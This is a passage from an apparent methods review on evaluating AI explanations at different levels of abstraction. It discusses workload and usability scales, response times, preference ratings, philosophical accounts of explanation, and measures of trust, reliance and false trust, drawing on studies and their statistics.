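Even on identical scales, a score of 40 has no fixed meaning. Hart notes that ratings depend on what people did just before and on the range of tasks they have in mind, and that researchers have no agreed point at which workload becomes too high. This is a problem when each participant sees only one level of abstraction, because they have no other level to compare it with. Starting everyone on the same easy and hard practice tasks would give them a common reference.

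Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* They tested the NASA-TLX and another workload questionnaire on a typical computer task. If both measure the same thing, their results should agree, but the study found little evidence that they did. It also found little evidence that either questionnaire was sensitive to differences that matter to HCI researchers. One difficulty is that "mental workload" has no settled meaning, and a review they cite found 68 definitions.

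Low reported mental effort isn't always a good sign, because someone who gives up on an explanation may report very little. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people who remembered more of a conversation also reported slightly more mental demand (r = 0.13).

### Single ratings and usability scales

A single question, such as "How hard was this explanation to use?", takes seconds and can follow every task. According to NASA, single ratings of workload vary more between people than scores on its full Task Load Index. This matters most in small studies where each group sees a different explanation. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite earlier research suggesting that one scale can still give a good estimate. They advise researchers who use only one scale to draw conclusions about that scale alone and not to call it the Task Load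 Index.

Usability scales are designed for whole products. In the best known, the System Usability Scale, people respond to ten statements, such as whether they would like to use the system often or would need technical help with it, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. These statements suit a tool with menus and buttons, but they make little sense for one sentence spoken in a car. People may also give a tool a higher usability score without making better decisions with it. In the study of security warnings, programmers scored the newer version of the tool higher but were about as accurate with either version.

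*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of ease directly with accuracy. The researchers trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Each agent had a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible.

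For each question, participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. One hundred people answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. After each set of four questions, they rated how easy it had been to identify the goal, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average ease |
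|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 |

The sentence about the next action came second for ease, but people who read it did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It contained almost nothing about the agent's long-term goal. Removing parts of an explanation can likewise make it more pleasant to read while taking out what the reader needs.

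The reward forecast ranked last for ease but second for accuracy, though this contrast is weaker than it looks. The forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. People identified that goal 50.5 per cent of the time and averaged about 30 per cent on the other three. A rough test of the difference between the forecast and the sentence, treating all answers as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

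Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between people's ratings of ease and their accuracy. With only four questions per explanation, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would hide a modest correlation. But among people who gave the video and the sentence the same rating for ease, accuracy was still at least 20 points higher with the video, a difference that is hard to dismiss. The study can't show which level of abstraction is best, because the four explanations also differed in content and medium, but it does show that a rating of ease can't replace a test.

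### Timing people

Response time doesn't depend on how people interpret a rating scale, but what it measures depends on whether they can still see the explanation when they answer. If the explanation stays on the screen, the time includes reading, reasoning and answering. In the logic-program experiments, the explanation was no longer visible, so the time shows how quickly people could apply what they remembered.

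Lage and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments to find out which features of an explanation slow people down, and they kept the explanation on the screen. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each experiment. Three experiments were about what aliens liked to eat, and three parallel ones were about which medicines suited them. The researchers invented these domains so that nobody could use prior knowledge, and they provided a dictionary of the terms.

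Each explanation was a list of rules linking an alien's situation or symptoms to suitable food or drugs. People used these lists for simulation, counterfactual and verification tasks. In the verification task, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules.

In each domain, one experiment varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion (2 or 5). Another varied how often conditions recurred. The third is the most relevant to abstraction because it varied the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the explanation named them.

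An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. In an earlier version of the study, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave the example of "windy", which meant that an alien was checking the news or coughing. An explanation that names the concept needs two lines:

- Checking the news or coughing means windy.
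- If windy and at the weekend, vegetables.

An explanation that writes the concept into the rule needs only one, longer line:

- If checking the news or coughing, and at the weekend, vegetables.

The researchers expected named concepts to save time, as a programmer or textbook writer probably would too.

Everyone first answered three practice questions, and anyone who made a mistake got three more. Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed both sets and six who took more than five minutes on a single question, leaving only 367 of the 900. Each person saw every version within one experiment, so the exclusions could not give one version more capable readers than another. But the results describe people who could already follow such rules, and concept names might help others more.

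The researchers analysed response times only for correct answers and measured each person's times relative to that person's average. The table gives the estimated change in seconds for both domains:

| Change to the explanation | One domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written into the rules instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
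| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The number of concepts had a significant effect in both domains, the number of lines and terms in only one, and repetition in neither. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 9. A reader can skip an irrelevant line, but the researchers made every concept necessary for the answer, so each one added a step of reasoning as well as text.

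People were faster when they read fewer, longer lines without named higher-level concepts. This counts against the assumption that naming such concepts always makes an explanation easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the list harder to scan, since a reader had to find the definition and then the rule that used it. They propose testing this by highlighting the relevant terms.

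The result may not hold for familiar concepts. "Windy" is an unhelpful name for "checking the news or coughing", and people had no chance to get used to it because each question was about a different alien. Each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so the name saved little repetition. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. For example, a gardener who already thinks in terms of "wet habitat" might well benefit from seeing the phrase.

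Naming a concept also differs from the clustering in the plant experiments, where "water or mud" replaced the original habitat. The alien explanations kept all the details and added a name. The extra 13 and 8 seconds came from that addition, so they don't show that replacing details slows people down.

No feature of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People also rated each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), and these ratings mostly rose with response time. Each extra concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points. The type of task had a larger effect. People rated the counterfactual task harder than simulation in every experiment, by about a full point in two of them, and they were usually slower and less accurate on it.

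### Speed against accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so an explanation that is harder to use may cost them time, accuracy or some of both. Suppose people need 30 seconds to work through a detailed explanation and 20 for an abstract one. The instructions then decide where the difference appears:

| Instruction | Detailed explanation | Abstract explanation |
|---|---|---|
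| Take as long as you need | 90% correct, 30 seconds | 90% correct, 20 seconds |
| Answer within 20 seconds | 70% correct, 20 seconds | 90% correct, 20 seconds |

An experimenter who gave the first instruction and measured only accuracy would conclude that the level of abstraction makes no difference. Lage and colleagues similarly told their participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They think this explains their accuracy results, because it pushed any effect into the response times. In their pilot studies, time limits and requests for quick answers made people much less accurate, because people preferred to answer as time ran out rather than leave a question blank.

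The faster format may have reduced accuracy. In the published figures, the odds of a correct answer were about 22 per cent lower in one domain and 16 per cent lower in the other when the concepts were written into the rules. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 and 0.22), but combining them gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence because it comes from looking back through many results for a pattern, but it is a good reason to report time and accuracy together.

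Payment affects participants in a similar way to instructions. Towers and colleagues paid £5 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes, or about £21 an hour. Someone who rushed through in half the time earned twice that rate. With a fixed payment, the longer explanation offers the most time to save by skimming, so its readers may answer less accurately even though their times look normal. Lage and colleagues say that pay may also have affected the ratings, because an explanation that slowed people down lowered their hourly earnings.

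A bonus for correct answers would give participants more reason to read carefully. Whatever the experimenter chooses, the instructions and payment must be the same for every level of abstraction.

Lage and colleagues counted response times only for correct answers, which avoids timing people who clicked at random. This method can mislead if one explanation leads to many more mistakes, because the remaining correct answers will come mainly from the most able people and the easiest questions. The worse explanation may then look fast.

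### What a short reading time can mean

A person who spends four seconds on an explanation may have found it very clear or may not have read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study that faced this problem. Participants predicted whether university students would complete their degrees or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice based on a table of data, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. One group saw only the suggestion. Three other groups also saw an explanation of which data had mattered, as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

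The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the longer explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases.

These people weren't necessarily careless. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some may have read the instruction but ignored it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong.

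Quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those who took more than 20 seconds. Spillner and colleagues infer that even a glance must have given people useful information. But that information could have come from the AI's suggestion alone. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, so anyone who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have scored 73 per cent. People probably also took longer over the harder cases.

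The format also affected how long people took. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4 times as long with the text, although all three contained the same information. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of this to the time each format takes to read. An abstract explanation with fewer words would also save time, even if its ideas were no easier to grasp.

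A few people take several minutes, which raises the mean. The mean time for the final choice was 13.2 seconds, but the median was only 5.9. Using the median, or analyzing the logarithms of the times as Spillner and colleagues did, keeps a few slow readers from having too much influence on the result.

An experimenter can interpret a short time only if they know whether the person took in the explanation. Showing the explanation on its own page separates reading time from answering time, and a question that people can answer only from the explanation helps identify those who skipped it. If readers of the abstract version are faster and answer this question as well as other readers, that version is probably easier to use. If they are faster but do no better than guessing, they may have clicked past the explanation.

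## Asking people which explanation they prefer

An experimenter can also ask people which explanation they prefer. The answers help predict which version people will choose to read and what they will complain about, but they are a poor measure of comprehension.

### Satisfaction scales and side-by-side ratings

A satisfaction scale lists statements about an explanation, and people say how strongly they agree with each one. Blom and colleagues took five statements from a scale that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, and people rated them from 1 to 7. In slightly shortened form, they are:

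- I understand why the system made the prediction.
- The explanation provides sufficient detail.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- The explanation is complete.
- The explanation is trustworthy.

The first statement measures whether people feel that they understand, not whether they do. The last measures self-reported trust, which is a separate outcome. Reporting each statement separately is therefore better than averaging them.

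People can rate a single explanation or two versions side by side. A passenger who hears only "a vehicle is ahead" may be content, and may notice that the cyclist was left out only after seeing a version that mentions one. Side-by-side ratings show which version people would choose if they had both. If a product will offer only one version, ratings from people who have seen only that version are more relevant.

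In a side-by-side study, the experimenter should randomise which version appears first. Blom and colleagues always put the more abstract one first, but they ran a shorter study with 35 people and found that the order made no difference.

### The philosophical case for leaving details out

Some philosophers argue that removing details improves an explanation. Strevens (2011), in a summary of his book *Depth*, proposes that a good explanation of an event includes only the causes that made a difference to whether it happened, and leaves out those that affected only how it happened.

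The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his procedure. It starts with a full list of causal facts from which the event follows. It then removes any fact that isn't needed for the event to follow, and replaces facts with weaker ones wherever the event would still follow. For a broken window, the full list would include everything that shaped the pattern of the cracks, but most of this is removed if the question is only why the window broke.

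The two steps closely resemble removal and clustering. If a car stops for anything on wheels in its lane, an explanation of why it stops for a cyclist can omit the colour of the cyclist's jacket (removal) and replace "cyclist" with "vehicle" (clustering), because it still follows that the car will stop.

Garfinkel made a related argument in 1981 against overly detailed explanations, which he called "too true to be good". If an explanation of a car accident includes both the driver's speed and shirt colour, it doesn't cover a second accident at the same speed in which the driver wore a different shirt. An explanation that includes only the speed covers both accidents and shows what to change to prevent the next one.

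An explanation can also be too abstract. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet one. There are three candidate explanations for the peck:

- The pigeon saw something scarlet.
- The pigeon saw something red.
- The pigeon saw something red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food.

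The first explanation wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a different shade of red. The third is true if tickling and food also make the pigeon peck, but it gives too little information about what happened this time. Blanchard argues that "red" is the best explanation because it identifies what someone could have changed to prevent the peck.

Other philosophers defend detail, and some think that an ideal explanation of a mechanism would include as much relevant detail as possible. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, argue that concrete, story-like explanations help people mentally simulate events. Someone who hears that a guest wore a bathing suit to a beach wedding and found everyone else in formal clothes will quickly infer that she was embarrassed. It is much harder to infer this from the abstract statement that a false belief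 led her to violate a social norm in public.

A survey can't settle what makes an explanation good, but it can show whether readers value the same things as these philosophers.

### Six experiments on everyday explanations

In *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) tested whether people agree that explanations should leave out what made no difference. In each of two experiments, 61 people read a made-up newspaper report about a landslide or a bad strawberry harvest, then rated three explanations on a slider from "poor" to "excellent". For the landslide, the concrete explanation gave exact facts, such as a slope of 37 degrees, while the abstract one mentioned a "steep slope". The third added irrelevant details to the concrete one, such as whether the plants on the hill were edible.

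People gave the abstract explanation the lowest ratings in both experiments, about half a standard deviation below the concrete one. Irrelevant details did not significantly lower the ratings, although people said when asked later that these details had hardly contributed to the event. They also considered the slope being steep at least as much a cause as it being 37 degrees. They therefore recognised what had made a difference but did not prefer the explanation that mentioned only that.

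To check whether exact numbers simply look impressive, the researchers added ranges to the abstract version, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", but its ratings did not change.

The other four experiments each used 12 short stories and changed one detail at a time. In one story, Michael drinks eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic at Joe's bar and then has a road accident. The concrete explanation lists the drinks, the abstract one replaces them with "an excessive amount of alcohol", and the irrelevant one adds the name of the bar. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

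| Comparison | People | Concrete version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete or with an irrelevant detail | 61 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Concrete or abstract | 60 | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| Concrete or with an irrelevant detail, new stories | 44 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Obscure concrete term or abstract | 36 | 68.2 | 82.5 |

The preference for concrete explanations reversed in the last experiment, where the concrete versions used terms that hid the cause from most readers. For example, one concrete version explained a warehouse fire by the presence of ethyl chloride, while the abstract version mentioned "a highly flammable material". People preferred the abstract version in 11 of the 12 stories.

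Irrelevant details lowered the ratings significantly in only one of the four experiments that included them. (The researchers count the landslide and strawberry experiments as one, which makes it one in three.)

These results make sense if people prefer the version that lets them infer more. Nearly everyone knows that eight vodka shots and three gins are too many for a driver, so the concrete version conveys both the abstract reason and the exact drinks. A reader who has never heard of ethyl chloride can't infer the danger from the name. But the last experiment varied technical vocabulary along with abstraction. Adding a third version, such as "ethyl chloride, a highly flammable material", would show whether people like the detail once they can see why it matters.

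Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest other reasons people may prefer detailed explanations. Detail may make the writer seem more expert or truthful, or help the reader picture the event. The reader's purpose may also matter. An insurance agent might want the particulars of one accident, while a policymaker might want an explanation that applies to many.

The experiments did not test comprehension, and the materials were poorly suited to testing it because participants had already read the facts and could learn little from the explanations. The stories also described single events, and the researchers leave open how people would rate explanations of general patterns. Someone who wants to know how a system generally makes decisions might find abstract explanations more useful.

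### Ratings of shortened proofs

Blom and colleagues asked a similar question about an automated system's predictions of illegal activity at sea and extreme weather. They excluded 12 of their 123 online participants for giving nonsensical answers or finishing too quickly or slowly. Each of the remaining 111 rated both explanations in six pairs on the five statements. The explanations in a pair differed in whether they included repeated facts, background knowledge and the inference rules that linked the facts to the conclusion.

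For each of the nine comparisons, the table gives the average agreement that each version was satisfying, how many of the five statements had a p-value below 0.1, and how many remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 tests (a threshold of 0.0011).

| What the longer version added | Shorter version | Longer version | p < 0.1 | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5.57 | 5.14 | 2 | 0 |
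| Background, with rules in both versions | 5.77 | 5.71 | 3 | 0 |
| Background, with rules in neither version | 5.05 | 5.83 | 5 | 4 |
| Rules, with background in both versions | 5.09 | 5.74 | 5 | 2 |
| Rules, with background in neither version | 4.90 | 6.23 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules and background | 4.95 | 6.24 | 5 | 5 |
| Repetition and rules | 4.92 | 5.24 | 5 | 3 |
| Repetition and background | 4.94 | 5.82 | 5 | 3 |
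| Rules instead of background | 5.00 | 5.82 | 3 | 0 |

People mostly preferred the longer version, especially when it added the inference rules. In the comparison of rules with background knowledge, about 56 per cent said having the rules was more helpful. Many commented that the rules helped them connect the facts.

Blom and colleagues report significance inconsistently. They set their threshold at 0.1 but describe a result with p = 0.083 as not significant. They also report no significant difference on any statement in three comparisons: adding only repetition, adding background when both versions had rules, and rules versus background. But in their appendix, 8 of the 15 tests in these comparisons have p-values below 0.1. Two of the 8, both for repetition, have p = 0.018, which is also below the usual threshold of 0.05.

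With 45 tests at a threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce four or five significant results on average. The appendix contains 38, of which 22 remain significant after the correction. All 22 favour the longer version, so running many tests does not explain the general preference for more detail.

The number of comparisons is also confusing. The text reports differences on all five statements for "10 of the 18 pairs", then discusses one pair with a partial difference and three with none, which makes only 14. The appendix has nine comparisons, five of which differed on every statement at the 0.05 level. Each comparison used two scenarios, so the researchers probably counted these five twice to get 10. Counting the other four twice as well brings the total to 18, so no comparison is missing.

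However, some ratings may be missing. If 111 people each rated six pairs, there should be 666 pairs of ratings, or about 74 for each of the nine comparisons. Blom and colleagues report 33 to 39 people per pair, which is about right for one scenario but half of what two should provide. They say they combined the ratings from both groups of scenarios, so it is unclear whether the appendix covers all the data.

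The ratings for repetition show why an average over the five statements can mislead. The longer version only restated facts and spelled out trivial steps, yet people rated it higher for sufficient detail (5.89 compared with 5.51) and completeness (5.89 compared with 5.35). Repetition can apparently make an explanation seem more complete. The longer version scored lower for being satisfying and trustworthy, though not significantly, and averaged over all five statements, the versions differ by only 0.07 points. The published test statistic for sufficient detail implies that 14 people rated the repetitive version higher, 4 rated it lower, and the rest rated the two equally.

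Blom and colleagues also conclude that people gave lower ratings to explanations containing common-sense knowledge. The evidence comes mainly from comments. One person, for example, dismissed the comparison of temperatures in the heatwave explanation as common sense. But in the comparison that included this scenario, people rated the longer version slightly higher on four of the five statements and only 0.06 points lower on the fifth. It is safer to say that people found such information unnecessary than that they disliked it.

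Each comparison used only two scenarios, so the results may also depend on which details were deleted. Background knowledge seemed to matter only when the inference rules were missing. This could be a real effect of the rules, or it could have arisen because one comparison deleted an obvious fact about temperatures while the other deleted the humidity forecast behind the asthma prediction. Testing every version on the same scenarios would separate these possibilities.

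The five industry experts, who saw only the maritime scenarios, also tended to rate the longer version higher and complained about repetition. One valued the definition of illegal fishing because it was not obvious that the offence can occur without any fish being involved. Even experts may therefore want a rule when a familiar phrase has a technical meaning they might not expect.

### Higher and lower goals

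An explanation of an action can also cite either its immediate goal or a broader one. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, about 2010) studied this with software characters for training games. Each character had a hierarchy of goals, with its actions at the bottom, and beliefs that determined when it pursued them. If a character cycles to the shop, its immediate goal is to get there and its higher goal is to buy ingredients. The higher goal is the better explanation here because the immediate goal explains almost nothing.

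This difference doesn't quite match the definition of abstraction used for the cyclist and the vehicle. Buying ingredients is a further reason for the trip, whereas "vehicle" is a vaguer description of the same obstacle. An experiment on goals therefore changes both which reason people get and how general it is.

Harbers and colleagues ran three small studies:

- Eight navy instructors chose explanations of actions during a fire on a ship. For actions that had to follow a set order, they chose the immediate goal 51 per cent of the time and the higher goal 21 per cent. For actions that were all necessary but had no set order, the higher goal led by 50 per cent to 33.
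- Twenty people with no firefighting experience chose explanations of a firefighter's actions. They mostly preferred beliefs, which they chose up to 97 per cent of the time for actions that depended on the situation.
- Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a cook's actions from 1 to 5. They rated immediate goals slightly above beliefs, at 2.9 to 3.2 compared with 2.4 to 2.8.

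The instructors' preference for higher goals rests on only 24 choices, 12 for the higher goal and 8 for the immediate one. Harbers and colleagues suggest that experienced and inexperienced people differ because newcomers find it harder to infer what a character believes than what it wants, while experts may overlook this difficulty. But the studies also used different tasks and ways of asking, so they don't isolate the effect of experience.

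When the instructors wrote their own explanations, 62 of the 88 contained only one belief or goal and the rest contained two. Short explanations may seem sufficient to the person writing them but not to the reader. In a later survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found evidence that explanations with a single factor were too short. People particularly liked explanations that included what the agent valued. Harbers and colleagues had already recommended giving both the belief and the goal directly above an action.

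### Preferences for shorter explanations

People sometimes prefer explanations with less detail. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 30 of 39 participants wanted to see only the most important features behind a prediction rather than all of them. For rule-based explanations, 32 of 38 wanted only the few most important conditions.

This result is compatible with the preference for concrete explanations. A list of the top few features leaves out minor ones but still names each remaining feature and gives its importance, whereas "excessive alcohol" loses precise information about the main cause. People may be happy with removal but unhappy with clustering, though no single study has compared the two in this way on the same material.

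People also leave things out when they build explanations themselves. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, participants defended a claim against counterarguments by selecting arguments from a list that included an unrelated one. They chose sufficient, compact and minimal sets more often than the researchers' baselines predicted.

People don't always prefer a longer list of causes. In the first experiment of *Plural Causes*, people preferred explanations that mentioned the most causes, but in the second they sometimes rated an explanation with two events above one with three. The paper proposes that people balance two aims, because mentioning more causes gives a fuller account of what happened but can also give the wrong impression of what the outcome depended on.

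People's answers may depend on the options they are given. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports on eight people who used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Six preferred a medium level of detail, two preferred detailed explanations and none chose "brief". The researchers conclude that terse explanations are insufficient. But with three labelled options, some people may have picked the middle one because it sounded reasonable. Showing them actual explanations without labels would be a better test. Eight people are also too few to rule out much.

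### When preference tracks comprehension

People can judge an explanation well when they can see what it lacks. A reader who doesn't recognise "ethyl chloride" knows that something is missing, so a low rating probably reflects a failure to understand. Ratings are less informative when an explanation looks adequate but leaves out something the reader doesn't know to look for.

The clearest evidence comes from placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but give no useful information. An example for the car would be "Stopping because of the current traffic situation." *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people were about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with actionable ones, which could guide their behaviour. Nor did people rate the two kinds significantly differently on how well they explained. The researchers suggest that people were too inexperienced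 to recognise a good explanation, even when it affected their performance.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a task about Social Security, which participants knew little about. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with high test scores, and the tests identified the actionable explanations better than the ratings did. This is a serious problem for research on abstraction because abstract explanations are often meant to help newcomers.

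A feeling of understanding can also have causes unrelated to the explanation. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that it comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Hindsight may be especially strong when people already know the system's decision, as they did in the studies of ships and storms. Once readers know that a blizzard warning was issued, "high winds and heavy snowfall" seems like an obvious reason for it, but they might not have predicted the warning from those facts.

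People may also like an explanation because it matches how they would have made the decision themselves. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then had a language model write explanations that referred to the cues the interviewees used, such as whether a review described a believable experience. Participants in a study of 166 people rated these explanations higher than highlighted words on satisfaction, understandability, persuasiveness and other qualities.

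The written explanations were probably easier to follow, but the comparison varied format as well as level of abstraction. The ratings also don't measure whether people learned how the detector worked. If the detector relied on statistical patterns in the words, an explanation about believable experiences could be convincing but unfaithful.

Asking people what they prefer can also miss a real benefit, as the usefulness ratings did in the 2026 experiment by Saribatur and colleagues. Participants had no second version to compare with their own. Asking them to choose between two versions at the end might have revealed a preference, though not necessarily for the version that worked better.

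Experimenters can check whether a rating scale is useful by including a placebic explanation, which is worded like an explanation but gives no real reason. If people rate "the current traffic situation" as highly as "a cyclist stopped on my lane", the scale doesn't measure whether an explanation contains a reason. Experimenters should also tell participants what the explanation is for when asking the question, because the best level of detail depends on the purpose.

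Preferences are most useful when collected alongside test scores. If people prefer the detailed version and score equally well with both, a designer can give them the detailed one. If they prefer the detailed version but score higher with the abstract one, the designer could show the abstract version first and offer the details on request.

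## Measuring trust and reliance

Experimenters measure what people say about a system separately from what they do with its output, because the two can differ. A passenger may say that they trust a self-driving car but keep a foot over the brake, or distrust the car but ride in it every day because there is no bus. Experimenters also need to know whether the output was right, because trusting a system when it is wrong doesn't help people.

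### Trust, reliance and false trust

Researchers measure self-reported trust with questionnaires. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether they could trust an AI tool, were confident in it and found it reliable. They asked the same questions about the supporting information that came with the tool's answers. Asking about both is sensible because people may trust an explanation without trusting the system, or the reverse.

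Reliance is how often people act on the system's output, for example by accepting its answers. False trust is accepting a wrong output, so experimenters must include some wrong outputs to measure it.

Suppose two groups judge the same 20 answers from a system, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong. One group reads an abstract explanation of each answer and the other a detailed one. A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table shows a typical reader from each group:

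| | Abstract version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 13 of 14 (93%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All answers accepted (reliance) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Readers of the abstract version relied on the system more but decided correctly less often. They would have done just as well by accepting all 20 answers without reading anything. An experimenter who measured only reliance, or only asked about trust, might have concluded that the abstract version was better.

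The abstract version could be better with a more accurate system, because its readers reject fewer right answers. If each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, both groups would make the same share of correct decisions with a system that is right 87.5 per cent of the time. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, readers of the abstract version would make 89 per cent of their decisions correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the detailed version. Papers should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, so that others can estimate the results for a different system. Counting correct decisions also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although accepting a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

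Researchers calculate false trust as either the share of wrong answers that people accept or the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the abstract version, these are 5/6 (83 per cent) and 5/18 (28 per cent). The first measure is easier to interpret because the second also depends on how many right answers people accept. If a reader accepted five wrong answers but only seven right ones instead of 13, the second measure would rise to 5/12 (42 per cent), while the first would stay at 5/6.

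### Testing what people do

Irons and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. They had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People could consult the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
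|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates in the last row follow from the two rows above, assuming exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People with the AI explanation trusted the answers most, accepted the most and missed the most errors. However, the share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), because people with the AI explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown the large difference in false trust.

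The higher trust applied only to the AI's answers. People trusted the AI explanation no more than the article or the paragraphs, so a questionnaire about the explanation alone would not have detected the effect. The study does not isolate the effect of the level of abstraction, because the researchers told the language model to justify each answer, whereas the article and the paragraphs contained no arguments.

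Irons and colleagues treated an acceptance rate of about 70 per cent as appropriate because 70 per cent of the answers were right. This is a useful first check, but a matching rate does not show that people accepted the right answers. If 14 of 20 answers were right, someone who accepted 14 at random would also have a rate of 70 per cent, but would decide correctly only 58 per cent of the time on average.

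People may also accept an answer because they had already reached it themselves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. This procedure allows two more informative measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
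- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If a participant is initially wrong on five problems that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on four, their relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. If they are initially right on four problems that the AI gets wrong, and keep their answer on three, their relative self-reliance is 75 per cent.

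These measures need many disagreements between the person and the AI. If the AI gives only six wrong answers, a person who could solve half of those problems alone would provide just three cases for measuring relative self-reliance. Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also make people more critical of it, so the results may not apply to a product that shows the AI's answer straight away.

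Experimenters also have to decide whether to tell people after each decision if it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation and others for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistants 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 21 per cent. Without this feedback, people did not learn which assistants were reliable, and followed the reliable ones 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 48 per cent.

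Feedback on whether the system was right changes what an experiment on abstraction measures, because participants can learn how accurate the system is from its record and may pay less attention to the explanations. Leaving feedback out is more realistic for products whose users rarely find out whether the output was right. If participants do get feedback, the order of right and wrong answers should be random or the same for every level of abstraction. Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell once people saw mistakes, so a group that saw errors early would probably rely on the system less from then on.

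### How well ratings predict behaviour

Across all participants in the study by Irons and colleagues, trust in the AI's answers correlated with the share of answers accepted (r = 0.57). Trust accounted for about a third of the variation in reliance. Some of this correlation comes from the group that saw the AI explanation, which scored high on both measures. Participants also rated their trust at the end, so they may have inferred that they trusted the tool from having accepted most of its answers.

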